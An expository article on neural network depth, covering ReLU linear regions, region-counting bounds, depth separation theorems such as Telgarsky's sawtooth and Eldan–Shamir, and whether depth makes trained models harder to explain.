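# Neural network depth: what it adds to the functions a network can represent, and whether it makes trained models harder to explain

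## Depth, width, linear regions and what it means to explain a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple functions, called units, arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and its output is another list, such as a probability for each kind of object the photograph might show. The depth of a network is the number of layers a signal passes through from input to output, and its width is the number of units in a layer. Researchers have studied what depth adds to the functions a network can compute, and have worried that it makes networks harder to understand. These two issues are easy to confuse because the best-known theorems about depth concern complexity, and complex things are often hard to explain.

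### Units, layers and ReLU

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and one more number, the bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For input x, a layer outputs σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases and σ is the activation function. People choose the depth, the widths and the activation function before training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time to reduce the error on a collection of examples.

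Without activation functions, adding layers would not let a network represent any more functions. Suppose one layer computes 3x + 1 and the next doubles its input and subtracts 5. Together they compute 2(3x + 1) − 5 = 6x − 3, which is again one multiplication and one addition. The same is true of a hundred such layers. Mathematicians call a function of this form affine, but papers on neural networks mostly call it linear.

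The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the most commonly used activation function, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025). It turns a sum z into max(0, z), so negative sums become zero and positive sums stay unchanged. A unit is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero.

The unit h₁(x) = max(0, 4x) has one input. It outputs 0 below x = 0 and 4x above, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at one breakpoint. A second unit, h₂(x) = max(0, 8x − 2), outputs 0 until x = 0.25. Both units come from a larger example in the survey. Here, the network's output is the difference between them, g(x) = h₁(x) − h₂(x).

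| Input | h₁ | h₂ | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| x between 0 and 0.25 | on | off | 4x |
| x above 0.25 | on | on | 4x − (8x − 2) = 2 − 4x |

The graph is flat, then rises to 1, then falls. At each breakpoint, the formulas on the two sides give the same value, so the function has corners but no jumps.

The same thing happens with any number of layers. A unit that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged, and a unit that is off outputs zero. So while no unit switches, each layer is affine, and so is the whole network. The formula can change only where some unit switches. A network with N units has at most 2^N combinations of on and off, so the whole function consists of finitely many linear pieces. With two inputs, a first-layer unit switches along a line instead of at a point, and with more inputs it switches along a flat surface of higher dimension. Units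 in later layers switch along boundaries that can be bent in the input space, because the earlier layers apply different affine functions in different parts of it.

Depth begins to matter when a second layer receives g(x). Between x = 0 and x = 0.5, g takes every value below 1 twice, once as it rises and once as it falls. A second-layer unit that switches when g equals 0.5 therefore has two breakpoints, at x = 0.125 and x = 0.375. Further layers can multiply the breakpoints in the same way, which produces the exponential growth in the theorems about depth.

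### Linear regions and activation patterns

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear. "Maximal" means that enlarging the set would include inputs where the function has a different formula. The function g has three linear regions.

An activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off for a given input. The patterns in the table are (off, off), (on, off) and (on, on). The fourth combination, (off, on), never occurs, because any input above 0.25 is also above 0. Typically, some combinations never occur. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three units, where three lines cut the plane into seven pieces, the most that three lines can make, so one of the eight combinations is missing.

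Different activation patterns can share the same linear region. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has one pattern for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, but its output is x everywhere, so it has a single linear region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) describes one way this can happen in deep networks. If every unit in some layer is off, the earlier units cannot affect the output, and many patterns merge into one region.

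Authors also differ over what they count as a region. Huchette and colleagues define a region by its set of active units, which allows two neighbouring regions to share a formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sets out several definitions, including one that does not require a region to be connected. The choice can change the total even for a small function. Adding a third unit, max(0, 4x − 2), to the output of the example above makes g equal 0 for every input above 0.5. The function then has four connected regions but only three distinct formulas, because the two flat ends share one. Here "linear region" always means a connected region.

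Inside a region, a ReLU network is as simple as any linear model. Anyone with the weights can take an input, record which units are active, set the rows of the inactive units to zero, and multiply the weight matrices together to get the exact formula for that region, y = Tx + t. Huchette and colleagues suggest that people might interpret networks this way, one region at a time, but they call inspecting every region directly prohibitive because the number of regions grows so quickly with the size of the network.

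### How a transformer differs

Large language models use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The length of that vector is the model's width. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and the resulting running sum, called the residual stream, connects the first layer to the last. One part of each layer, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the contents of the tokens in those proportions. The other part is a small ordinary network that processes each token separately, usually with a smooth activation function that bends gradually where ReLU has a corner. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The system selects one, appends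 it to the text and runs the network again.

Attention and smooth activations are not piecewise linear, so a count of linear regions does not apply directly to a transformer. The residual stream is less of an obstacle because, as Huchette and colleagues point out, a ReLU network can imitate skip connections by using extra units to pass values along. The general mechanism also carries over, since later layers in a transformer work on the results of earlier ones and can reuse them.

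A language model can write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its answer. The network runs once per token, and each written token feeds into the runs that follow. A model with a hundred layers that writes a thousand tokens of working can therefore carry out a much longer sequence of computations than a hundred layers allow in one run, with a readable token between one run and the next.

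### Four things an explanation might be

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone who has the weights can repeat every multiplication. But a person may still not understand the computation, a problem that philosophers of science had named before deep learning took off. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on why anyone should accept the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys put computer simulations in this stronger class because their computations are too fast and complex for any group of humans to reproduce or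 understand in practice.

As a yes-or-no test, this doesn't help much with depth, because a network of ten layers and one of a hundred would both fail it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which vary with the process, the person and what the person has learned so far. The philosopher Claus Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Anyone who claims that deeper models are more opaque needs some graded notion of this sort. They also need to specify what people are trying to explain, which could be at least four different things.

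One job of an explanation is to describe the whole function, so that a person could tell what the network will do with any input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the strictest form of transparency simulatability, which means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once, or step through all the calculations behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks for functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out. A complete list of a ReLU network's linear regions and their formulas would describe the network exactly, but a person could read the whole list and still be unable to state the rule behind it. Yet a short phrase can describe a function with many linear regions, such as a zigzag of a million equal teeth, which has about two million.

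Explaining one decision is a smaller task than explaining the whole network. Lipton notes that a decision tree can have an enormous number of branches while the path for any single case stays short, and so distinguishes simulatability based on the size of the model from simulatability based on the computation behind one prediction. For a ReLU network, the local formula y = Tx + t explains a single decision exactly, but it applies only within one linear region. Lipton makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output, because changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Creel objects to treating an explanation of single cases as an explanation of the whole. If one traceable path were enough, a program would count as transparent because somebody could follow the path that leads straight to an error message. Creel's own category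 for the single case, run transparency, covers more than the reason for a decision. It also covers the actual data and hardware, including events such as cosmic rays corrupting a telescope's memory.

People may instead want to understand the internal mechanism, meaning which parts do what and how they combine. Lipton calls this decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Creel calls it structural transparency, an understanding of how the code as written brings about the result. Creel argues that the parts of a deep network are so tiny, simple and numerous that a map of them would not be enough. One could trace the response of thousands of units to an image and still not know how much each contributed, or why the network classified the image correctly. The parts may also stand for nothing familiar. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity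 of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later term for this, representational opacity, and notes that features constructed by a machine may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

The last job is to follow a long piece of reasoning, which can be difficult because of the number of steps, even if each one is clear. Creel argues against Humphreys that the main problem is length rather than speed. A person can examine the logs after a program has finished, but checking a long program line by line could take more than a human lifetime. A chain of thought seems to help, because it leaves a record in ordinary language. But Lipton, discussing systems trained to produce the explanations that human players had given, warns that such explanations may look plausible without faithfully describing the system's decisions. A chain of thought differs from these explanations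 because its text feeds back into the computation. It still doesn't record what happens between two tokens, where depth matters directly because a deeper network has room for more steps.

Why training produced one network and not another is a separate question. Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for transparency about the learning process. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the lack of it "learning opacity" and distinguishes it from the opacity of a finished network's predictions.

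The answers can differ between jobs. Lipton therefore rejects the common view that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model with very many inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, whereas deep networks tend to start from raw data whose meaning is plain. A compact neural network may even be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

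### From complexity to opacity

The argument under test is that deeper models are harder to explain because depth lets a network compute exponentially more complex functions, as measured by their number of linear regions, and more complex functions are harder to explain.

Montúfar and colleagues, who proved some of the theorems, presented their region-counting paper at a conference in Montreal in December 2014. Their poster listed points for and against depth, and one of the points against was "Deep models are harder to inspect". The poster gives no argument or measurement to support this, and does not derive it from the region counts. Creel similarly says that additional layers, together with other features of modern networks such as mixed types of unit, increase both performance and opacity. That is also an assertion, though a reasonable one.

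The poster also gives some support to the opposite view. Its conclusions attribute the exponential complexity to replication, meaning that a later layer repeats its computation in every part of the input space that the earlier layers have mapped to the same values. The resulting function is complicated but has what the poster calls "intrinsic rigidity", and a repeating pattern may have a short description. The researchers also inspected a deep model, using the local linear formulas to draw what units in the third hidden layer of a face-recognition network respond to.

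The inference holds only if training finds functions with very many regions and the number of regions tracks difficulty in at least one of the four jobs. The theorems establish only that such networks exist. They also do not show that a network needs depth to approximate a wider range of functions, because a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Berzal (2026) stresses in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* that such approximation results guarantee nothing about efficiency, training, or performance on new data.

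There are alternatives to this inference. The simplest is that models become more opaque as they grow in either depth or width, because a larger model has more to explain. Another is that opacity rises with size and then falls, as models with more capacity come to represent the world in cleaner concepts that people share. Architecture and training may also matter more than size, in which case two models of equal depth and width could differ more in opacity than a small model and a large one.

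## Proofs that count linear regions

The argument that depth makes a network harder to explain starts from theorems about how many linear regions a network can have. These theorems all rely on the difference between adding a unit to a layer, which adds boundaries between regions, and adding a layer, which can add boundaries inside every region the earlier layers have made and so can multiply the number of regions.

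### One input

A network with a single hidden layer has one layer of units between its input and output. Here, the output is a weighted sum of those units plus a bias, with no ReLU applied to the sum. With one input, each hidden unit switches at a single point, so m units produce at most m breakpoints, which cut the line into at most m + 1 pieces. Doubling the number of units from 20 to 40 raises the maximum from 21 pieces to 41.

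Depth behaves differently, and a small function called the tent map shows why:

T(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

This function is the earlier example g stretched to twice its width. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, and computing it takes two units.

We can now apply T to its own output. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the outer T rises and falls once. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, and the outer T rises and falls again. T(T(x)) therefore has two teeth and four pieces, with breakpoints at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each piece again covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so applying T once more turns each piece into a full tooth, which makes eight pieces. After k applications there are 2^k pieces between 0 and 1.

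A network needs only two units per layer to do this, because the next layer's weights can perform the subtraction in T. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of one layer, the units in the next layer compute max(0, 2h₁ − 2h₂) and max(0, 4h₁ − 4h₂ − 2). Ten such layers have 20 units in total and produce 2^10 = 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce as many.

Within any piece left by the earlier layers, the next layer's inputs are affine in x, so each of that layer's n units can switch at most once. The layer can therefore split the piece into at most n + 1 parts, which limits L layers of n units to (n + 1)^L pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some network reaches this limit, provided that every layer has at least three units. Six layers of three units, 18 in all,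 can produce 4^6 = 4,096 pieces, four times as many as the tent map gets from 20 units.

The tent map falls short of the maximum number of pieces partly because its output is constant for inputs below 0. Both units in the first layer are off there, so later layers cannot divide that region. Earlier constructions with n units per layer had the same problem and multiplied the number of pieces by n per layer instead of n + 1. Serra and colleagues avoided it by choosing weights that keep at least one unit in every layer active on every piece.

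### Several inputs, one layer

With two inputs, the question becomes how many regions the switching lines of m units can cut a plane into. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, answer it by adding the lines one at a time. Suppose that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. A new line then crosses the m existing lines at m different points, which divide it into m + 1 segments. Each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions. Starting from one region and no lines, the total after m lines is

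1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

Eight lines give 37 regions, and 24 give 301.

The same argument works in higher dimensions. With three inputs, the boundaries are planes. The existing planes cut each new plane into pieces, and each piece splits one region. For n₀ inputs and m units, the maximum is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n₀),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. The mathematician Zaslavsky proved the general theorem about such arrangements in 1975, and Pascanu and colleagues applied it to ReLU layers.

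An arrangement reaches this maximum when it is in "general position", which rules out coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) points out that randomly drawn boundaries almost surely satisfy this condition. So almost any choice of weights for one fully connected layer produces the maximum number of regions over the whole input space, but deep networks have no comparable guarantee.

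For a fixed number of inputs n₀, the one-layer region count grows roughly as m^n₀, where m is the layer's width. With two inputs, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of regions.

### Folding

In a single layer, each boundary runs straight across the input space and appears once. A boundary from a later layer can appear many times, because the earlier layers may map different inputs to the same values.

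Pascanu and colleagues give an example with two inputs and four units: max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). Adding the first pair gives |x₁|, the distance of x₁ from zero, and adding the second pair gives |x₂|. The points (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) all become (3, 1), so the later layers produce the same output for all four. If a unit in the next layer switches along a line through (3, 1), its boundary appears in all four quadrants of the input plane, as mirror images. Montúfar and colleagues call this space folding. It is like folding a sheet of paper along both axes, cutting it, and opening it again.

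Depth can add linear regions even in tiny networks. With two inputs, a first layer of four units can fold the plane's four quadrants onto one. A second layer of four units can then divide that quadrant into 11 regions with four lines. Each of the four original quadrants contains a copy of these regions, so the network has 44 in total, while a single layer of eight units has at most 37. Folding twice before the last layer takes 12 units and gives 16 × 11 = 176 regions, compared with at most 79 for a single layer of 12.

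For layers of other widths, Pascanu and colleagues sort the units into groups of n₀ and arrange the boundaries so that each group has a region of the input space where only that group is on. The next layer's weights then stretch and shift each of these regions until its image covers the same ball, so any cut a later layer makes in the ball reappears in every region. A layer of n units has ⌊n/n₀⌋ groups (n/n₀ rounded down), and each layer before the last multiplies the count of regions by that number. The last layer multiplies it by the maximum number of regions a single layer of its width can produce.

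Montúfar and colleagues found a better use for the same units. They give each input coordinate its own group of p = ⌊n/n₀⌋ units, and the group folds that coordinate p times. With four units, the combination

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2) − 2 max(0, x − 3)

goes up, down, up and down between 0 and 1 as x moves from 0 to 4. With two units, the same recipe gives the tent map, apart from a change of scale. The folds in different coordinates are independent, so they form a grid. Four strips in one direction and four in the other make 16 squares, and the layer maps each of them onto the same unit square. Each layer before the last now multiplies the count by p^n₀ instead of p. For ten inputs and layers of 30 units, that raises the factor from 3 to 3^10 = 59,049.

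### An example with 24 units

The formulas are easier to compare for a small network, such as one with two inputs and 24 hidden units arranged either in one layer or in three layers of eight. The one-layer network has at most 301 linear regions.

The three-layer network follows the construction of Montúfar and colleagues. The first layer uses four units per input to fold 16 squares onto one. The second layer does the same to the result, so 16 × 16 = 256 cells of the input plane map to the same unit square. The eight units of the last layer divide that square along eight lines into 37 pieces. Each of the 256 cells contains a copy of these pieces, which makes 256 × 37 = 9,472 regions. Pieces on the two sides of a fold could merge only if the function were flat in the direction across the fold, and a suitable choice of weights in the last layer and the output prevents that.

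A deep network has more weights than a single-hidden-layer network with the same number of units, because it also has weights between its hidden layers. The three-layer network has 24 weights and biases in its first layer, 72 in each of the next two, and 9 at the output, for a total of 177. A single-hidden-layer network with two inputs needs four per unit and one more for the output bias, so with 177 it can have 44 units and at most 991 regions. Depth therefore gives at least 31 times as many regions for the same number of units but, taking 9,472 as the deep network's count, under ten times as many for the same number of weights and biases.

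Later work raised that figure. Serra and colleagues extended their method of gaining an extra piece per layer to networks with several inputs, which works if each layer has at least three units per input. The table compares their result with the two earlier lower bounds and the best upper bound for this network.

| Bound for three layers of eight, two inputs | Factor for each of the first two layers | Factor for the last layer | Regions |
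|---|---|---|---|
| Pascanu and colleagues, at least | 4 | 37 | 592 |
| Montúfar and colleagues, at least | 4² = 16 | 37 | 9,472 |
| Serra and colleagues, at least | 5² = 25 | 37 | 23,125 |
| Serra and colleagues, at most | 37 | 37 | 50,653 |

The maximum number of regions therefore lies between 23,125 and 50,653. Even the oldest lower bound exceeds the number of regions that a single layer of 24 units can produce, though it is below the 991 that a single layer of 44 units can reach.

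The advantage compounds with more layers. A fourth layer of eight units would raise the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues from 9,472 to 151,552, while eight more units in the single layer would raise its maximum from 301 to 529. But deeper networks still need weights between their layers. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) compares networks with at most Λ parameters and a fixed number T of hidden layers. With d inputs, the largest possible count grows like Λ raised to the power d⌈T/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For two inputs, the exponent is 2 with one or two hidden layers and 4 with three, so by this measure a second hidden layer does not improve the growth rate. The number of weights between two layers is the product of their widths, so making both wide uses up the allowed parameters. A third layer helps because the network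 can then have two wide layers with a narrow one between them.

### Upper bounds and narrow layers

The upper bounds generalise the argument for one input. Within a region left by the earlier layers, each unit in the next layer makes at most one straight cut. A layer of n units therefore splits the region into at most as many parts as n flat boundaries can make in a space whose dimension is no larger than the number of inputs or the width of any earlier layer. Multiplying these maximums across all layers gives the bound that Guido Montúfar published for ReLU networks in 2017.

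Goujon and colleagues proved a version for any piecewise-linear activation function. If each unit has κ linear pieces (a ReLU has two), a network of L layers whose hidden layers all have W units has at most (κW)^(L·n₀) regions, provided that W is at least the number of inputs, n₀. Depth and the number of inputs are in the exponent, while width and the number of linear pieces are in the base. The bound therefore allows the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

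Serra and colleagues tightened the upper bound on the number of linear regions in a ReLU network by accounting for units that are off, meaning they output zero. When only one unit in a layer is on, the layer maps a region of the plane onto a line, and later layers can divide that region only as they would divide a line. When every unit is off, the layer maps the region to a point. Later layers can't restore the lost dimensions, so a narrow layer lowers the bound more near the input than near the output.

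Suppose two inputs feed layers of 2, 11 and 11 units. The first layer cuts the plane into four quarters. In the quarter where both units are on, each later layer can split a region into up to 67 parts, which allows 67 × 67 = 4,489 regions. In two of the quarters only one unit is on, and each allows just 12 × 12 = 144. In the last quarter neither unit is on, so it stays whole. The bound for the whole network is 4,489 + 288 + 1 = 4,778. Putting the narrow layer last, with widths of 11, 11 and 2, raises the bound to 67 × 67 × 4 = 17,956, although both networks have 24 units. The effect of a narrow first layer is even clearer when it has a single unit, because all later boundaries must run parallel to each other in the input space.

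### When there are many inputs

*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) describes the exponential growth with depth as one piece of evidence that deepening a network does more for its expressivity than widening it. The examples so far support this, but they have only one or two inputs. Images and text have far more, and widening can then do more than deepening.

By the arrangement formula, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units even in a network with one hidden layer, as long as the layer has no more units than inputs. The units' boundaries can then cross so that every combination of on and off occurs, and m units give 2^m regions. A deeper network with m units cannot have more regions, because there are only 2^m on-off combinations.

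If the input to the same 24 units is a five-by-five grid of pixels, which has 25 numbers, one layer can reach 2^24 = 16,777,216 regions. For three layers of eight, the upper bound of Serra and colleagues is 5,900,722, because everything that reaches the second layer has already passed through only eight units. They proved that a single layer has a strictly higher maximum than the same units spread over several equal layers whenever there are at least as many inputs as hidden units. As the network gets deeper at a fixed width and the input grows with it, the deep network's maximum shrinks towards a negligible fraction of the shallow one's.

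Serra and colleagues showed that the number of linear regions in a deep network can grow exponentially with its total number of units when the input is large enough. A single wide layer on a large input can also have exponentially many regions. For example, a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 inputs, and a single layer of 1,000 units can divide that input space into 2^1000 regions, too many to list. If a large maximum number of regions were enough to make a network hard to explain, this shallow network would be hard to explain too.

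### Other kinds of network

A maxout unit outputs the largest of k affine functions, so it can have k linear pieces, compared with two for a ReLU. Montúfar and colleagues used a different folding argument to prove that maxout networks also gain linear regions exponentially with depth.

In a convolutional network, common in image recognition, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. The units' boundaries are usually not in general position, so the arrangement formula overestimates the number of regions. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020) derived the exact maximum for one such layer, which is much smaller than the formula gives. But sharing weights also reduces the number of parameters. Per parameter, convolutional networks can have more regions than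 fully connected ones, and under mild assumptions deep convolutional networks can have exponentially more than shallow ones.

Counting a transformer's linear regions requires an idealised version of the model. Su and Liu describe their earlier result for a limiting case in which each attention head (one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side) selects tokens outright instead of mixing them in proportions. For N tokens, H heads, vectors of length d and D layers, the maximum number of regions grows like N^(min(H, d − 1) × D) as the text gets longer, so the number of layers is again in the exponent. It is unclear how much this carries over to the soft attention of real models.

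### What a maximum leaves open

These theorems bound the largest number of regions that any setting of the weights can produce. Each lower bound comes from a network designed by hand to have many regions. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to such a network's weights leaves at least as many regions, because every linear region has some volume. Weights drawn at random from a bounded range would therefore have a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability of producing that many regions. Goujon and colleagues warn that the compositions that achieve the maximum could be very specific and hard to reach in practice. Studies of average counts, which come later, support this warning.

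A high maximum number of regions also does not mean that the network can represent every function with that many pieces. The ten-layer tent network has only 61 weights and biases. An arbitrary continuous function with 1,024 linear pieces on the same interval requires 1,023 breakpoints, 1,024 slopes and a starting height, or 2,048 numbers in all, so the network cannot set them all independently. Most of its pieces are copies, and changing one weight in an early layer moves many of them together. Pascanu and colleagues therefore treat the region count as an upper bound on a model's flexibility. They regard the dependence between regions as a strength, because a deep network with thousands of independent regions would badly overfit its training examples.

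The definition of a linear region can change the count for a particular network, but it matters less for the maximum. Serra and colleagues count activation patterns, and their bounds on the maximum also hold for connected regions.

The number of regions also doesn't measure their importance. Multiplying the output of the ten-layer tent network by one millionth still leaves 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, and a single hidden layer still needs at least 1,023 units to reproduce the function exactly. But the function now never rises above one millionth on that interval, so a network that always outputs zero is off by at most one millionth there. A proof that a shallow network must make a large error has to account for the size of the teeth as well as their number, as Telgarsky's approximation theorem does.

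## Proofs that shallow networks cannot match deeper ones

A shallow network that cannot reproduce a function exactly may still approximate it very closely. For example, a constant output of zero almost matches the ten-layer tent network's sawtooth when the teeth are only one millionth high. Eldan and Shamir (2015) point out in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that region counts do not directly give a lower bound on approximation error.

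A depth separation supplies such a bound. It consists of a function, a small deep network that computes it, and a proof that every shallower network makes at least a certain error unless it is far larger. The error is usually averaged over inputs from a probability distribution, which can be chosen to suit the proof. The proof has to cover every setting of the shallow network's weights, including those that no training run would reach.

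### Telgarsky's sawtooth

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses the tent map to build a classification problem. The problem has 1,024 evenly spaced points (0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on), labeled alternately 0 and 1. The ten-layer tent network, which has 20 units, outputs exactly these labels because its sawtooth equals 0 at even multiples of 1/1024 and 1 at odd multiples.

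By comparison, a network with a single hidden layer of 127 units has at most 128 linear pieces. Its output counts as a 1 when it is at least 1/2 and as a 0 otherwise. Telgarsky's count allows two changes of label per piece, one inside it and one at its end, so the predicted label is constant on each of at most 256 intervals. Intervals with only one or two points can hold at most 512 of the points. The other points, at least 512, are in intervals with three or more. Within each of these intervals, the true labels alternate while the prediction stays constant, so the network mislabels at least a third of the points. It therefore misclassifies at least 171 of the 1,024 points, or one in six.

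With ten more layers, the tent network has 40 units and the problem has about a million points. A single hidden layer gets at least a sixth of the points wrong at any width up to 131,071. At an intermediate depth of four hidden layers, 18 units per layer give at most 19^4 = 130,321 pieces, which is still too few, but 40 units per layer can give over 2.8 million, so the argument no longer rules that network out. The sawtooth therefore separates very different depths, but it does not show that one extra layer can save exponentially many units.

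In a second paper, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), Telgarsky measured the error over the whole interval instead of at selected points. A network with few layers can cross the height 1/2 only a limited number of times, so over most of the interval it stays on one side of 1/2 while the sawtooth goes back and forth. For about half of that stretch the sawtooth is on the other side, and there the gap between the two functions is at least the sawtooth's distance from 1/2. Since the teeth are all the same size, these gaps add up to a fixed minimum average error. Shrinking the teeth to a millionth of their height would shrink this minimum by the same factor.

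The resulting theorem is that, for every positive integer k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. Similar bounds hold for convolutional networks and for boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. When there are several inputs, the deep network's output depends only on the first, and the argument applies along every line parallel to that axis.

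These functions are extremely steep. A sawtooth with 2^k pieces climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/2^k, so its slope is 2^k. With 20 layers, changing the input by one millionth can change the output from 0 to 1.

These functions are also rare. Telgarsky proved that networks of the same deep design get at least a quarter of the labels wrong on most random labellings of a much smaller set of points, whose size grows only polynomially with k. The VC dimension is a standard measure of this ability to fit arbitrary labels. It is the largest number of points on which a network can produce every possible labelling. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* confirms that deeper networks have a larger VC dimension at a fixed number of weights. But Telgarsky's upper bound for ReLU networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers,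 so depth does not increase this ability exponentially.

### Depth 3 against depth 2

Eldan and Shamir showed that one extra layer can make an exponential difference. They count the output layer, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer and a depth-3 network has two.

Their function is approximately radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate such a function easily. The first layer can approximate the square of each coordinate, and the squares sum to the squared distance. The second layer then only has to approximate a function of that one number.

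In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output varies along only one direction in the input space. Eldan and Shamir analyse these units with the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a combination of waves. The waves that make up one unit all run in the same direction. Once the proof accounts for the distribution of inputs, each unit covers only a thin tube through the origin in the space of all possible waves. The target function contains many short waves running equally in all directions, which fill a shell far from the origin. In high dimensions, one tube covers an exponentially small part of that shell, so the network needs exponentially many units.

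For d inputs, the depth-3 network needs a width of order d^(19/4). Every depth-2 network has a squared error above some fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d. This holds for any weights and for nearly every activation function in use. The steepness of the target function grows only polynomially with d.

It was still unclear whether the number of inputs caused the difficulty. Rescaling the input or output trades off the function's steepness, the required accuracy and the size of the region that holds the data. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, calculate that if Eldan and Shamir's function has constant steepness and most of the data lies in a ball of radius 1, the error a shallow network is guaranteed to make shrinks like 1/d^5 as the number of inputs, d, grows. A shallow network might then be accurate enough for any practical purpose.

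Safran and colleagues found a function for which all three quantities stay constant. A depth-3 network of polynomial size can approximate it to any desired accuracy, but a depth-2 network cannot get its error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. The function is based on the problem of deciding, given two lists of bits, whether the number of positions where both lists have a 1 is odd.

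This result depends on an unusual distribution of data, most of which lies close to a set of exponentially many points. Hsu and colleagues proved in 2021 that when inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate any function whose steepness stays below a fixed limit, to any fixed accuracy. Under these conditions, a second hidden layer can't exponentially reduce the network size needed.

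### The link to threshold circuits

For ten years after these results, nobody found an exponential separation between two fixed depths of 3 or more. The reason seems to come from the much older study of Boolean circuits, which compute with bits.

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's theorem mirrors the depth hierarchy theorems of circuit complexity, in which shallow circuits cannot simulate deeper ones without growing exponentially. But circuit results do not carry over directly to neural networks, because the kind of unit matters. For example, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Eldan and Shamir note that a depth-2 neural network can compute it with about as many units as there are bits.

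Threshold circuits are much closer to neural networks. Their inputs are bits, and each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Nobody has proved that threshold circuits of some larger constant depth can efficiently compute a function that depth-3 threshold circuits cannot.

Proving such limits is harder from depth 4 upwards for an additional reason. In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich showed that a broad class of arguments, which they called natural proofs, cannot establish them for circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell from random ones. Most known techniques belong to this class, and threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that researchers believe to be pseudorandom.

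*Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) connects these problems to ReLU networks. Under mild assumptions, a proof separating ReLU networks of depth k ≥ 4 from networks of some larger constant depth would also separate threshold circuits of depth k − 2 from circuits of some larger constant depth. A proof for k = 5 would therefore solve the open problem about depth-3 circuits, and a proof for k ≥ 6 would face the natural-proofs obstacle.

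Their proof rewrites a ReLU network as a deeper one with small weights, in which most of the layers form a threshold circuit. If a shallow threshold circuit could replace those layers, the result would be a shallower network for the original function. So if the original function needs a deep network, those layers must compute a function that needs a deep threshold circuit.

Vardi and Shamir also explain why the existing examples could not simply be extended. As far as they knew, every separation for continuous data used a function that depended either on one coordinate or, after some rewriting, on the distance from the origin. They proved that, for such functions, networks of any constant depth greater than 3 have no more power than networks of depth 3.

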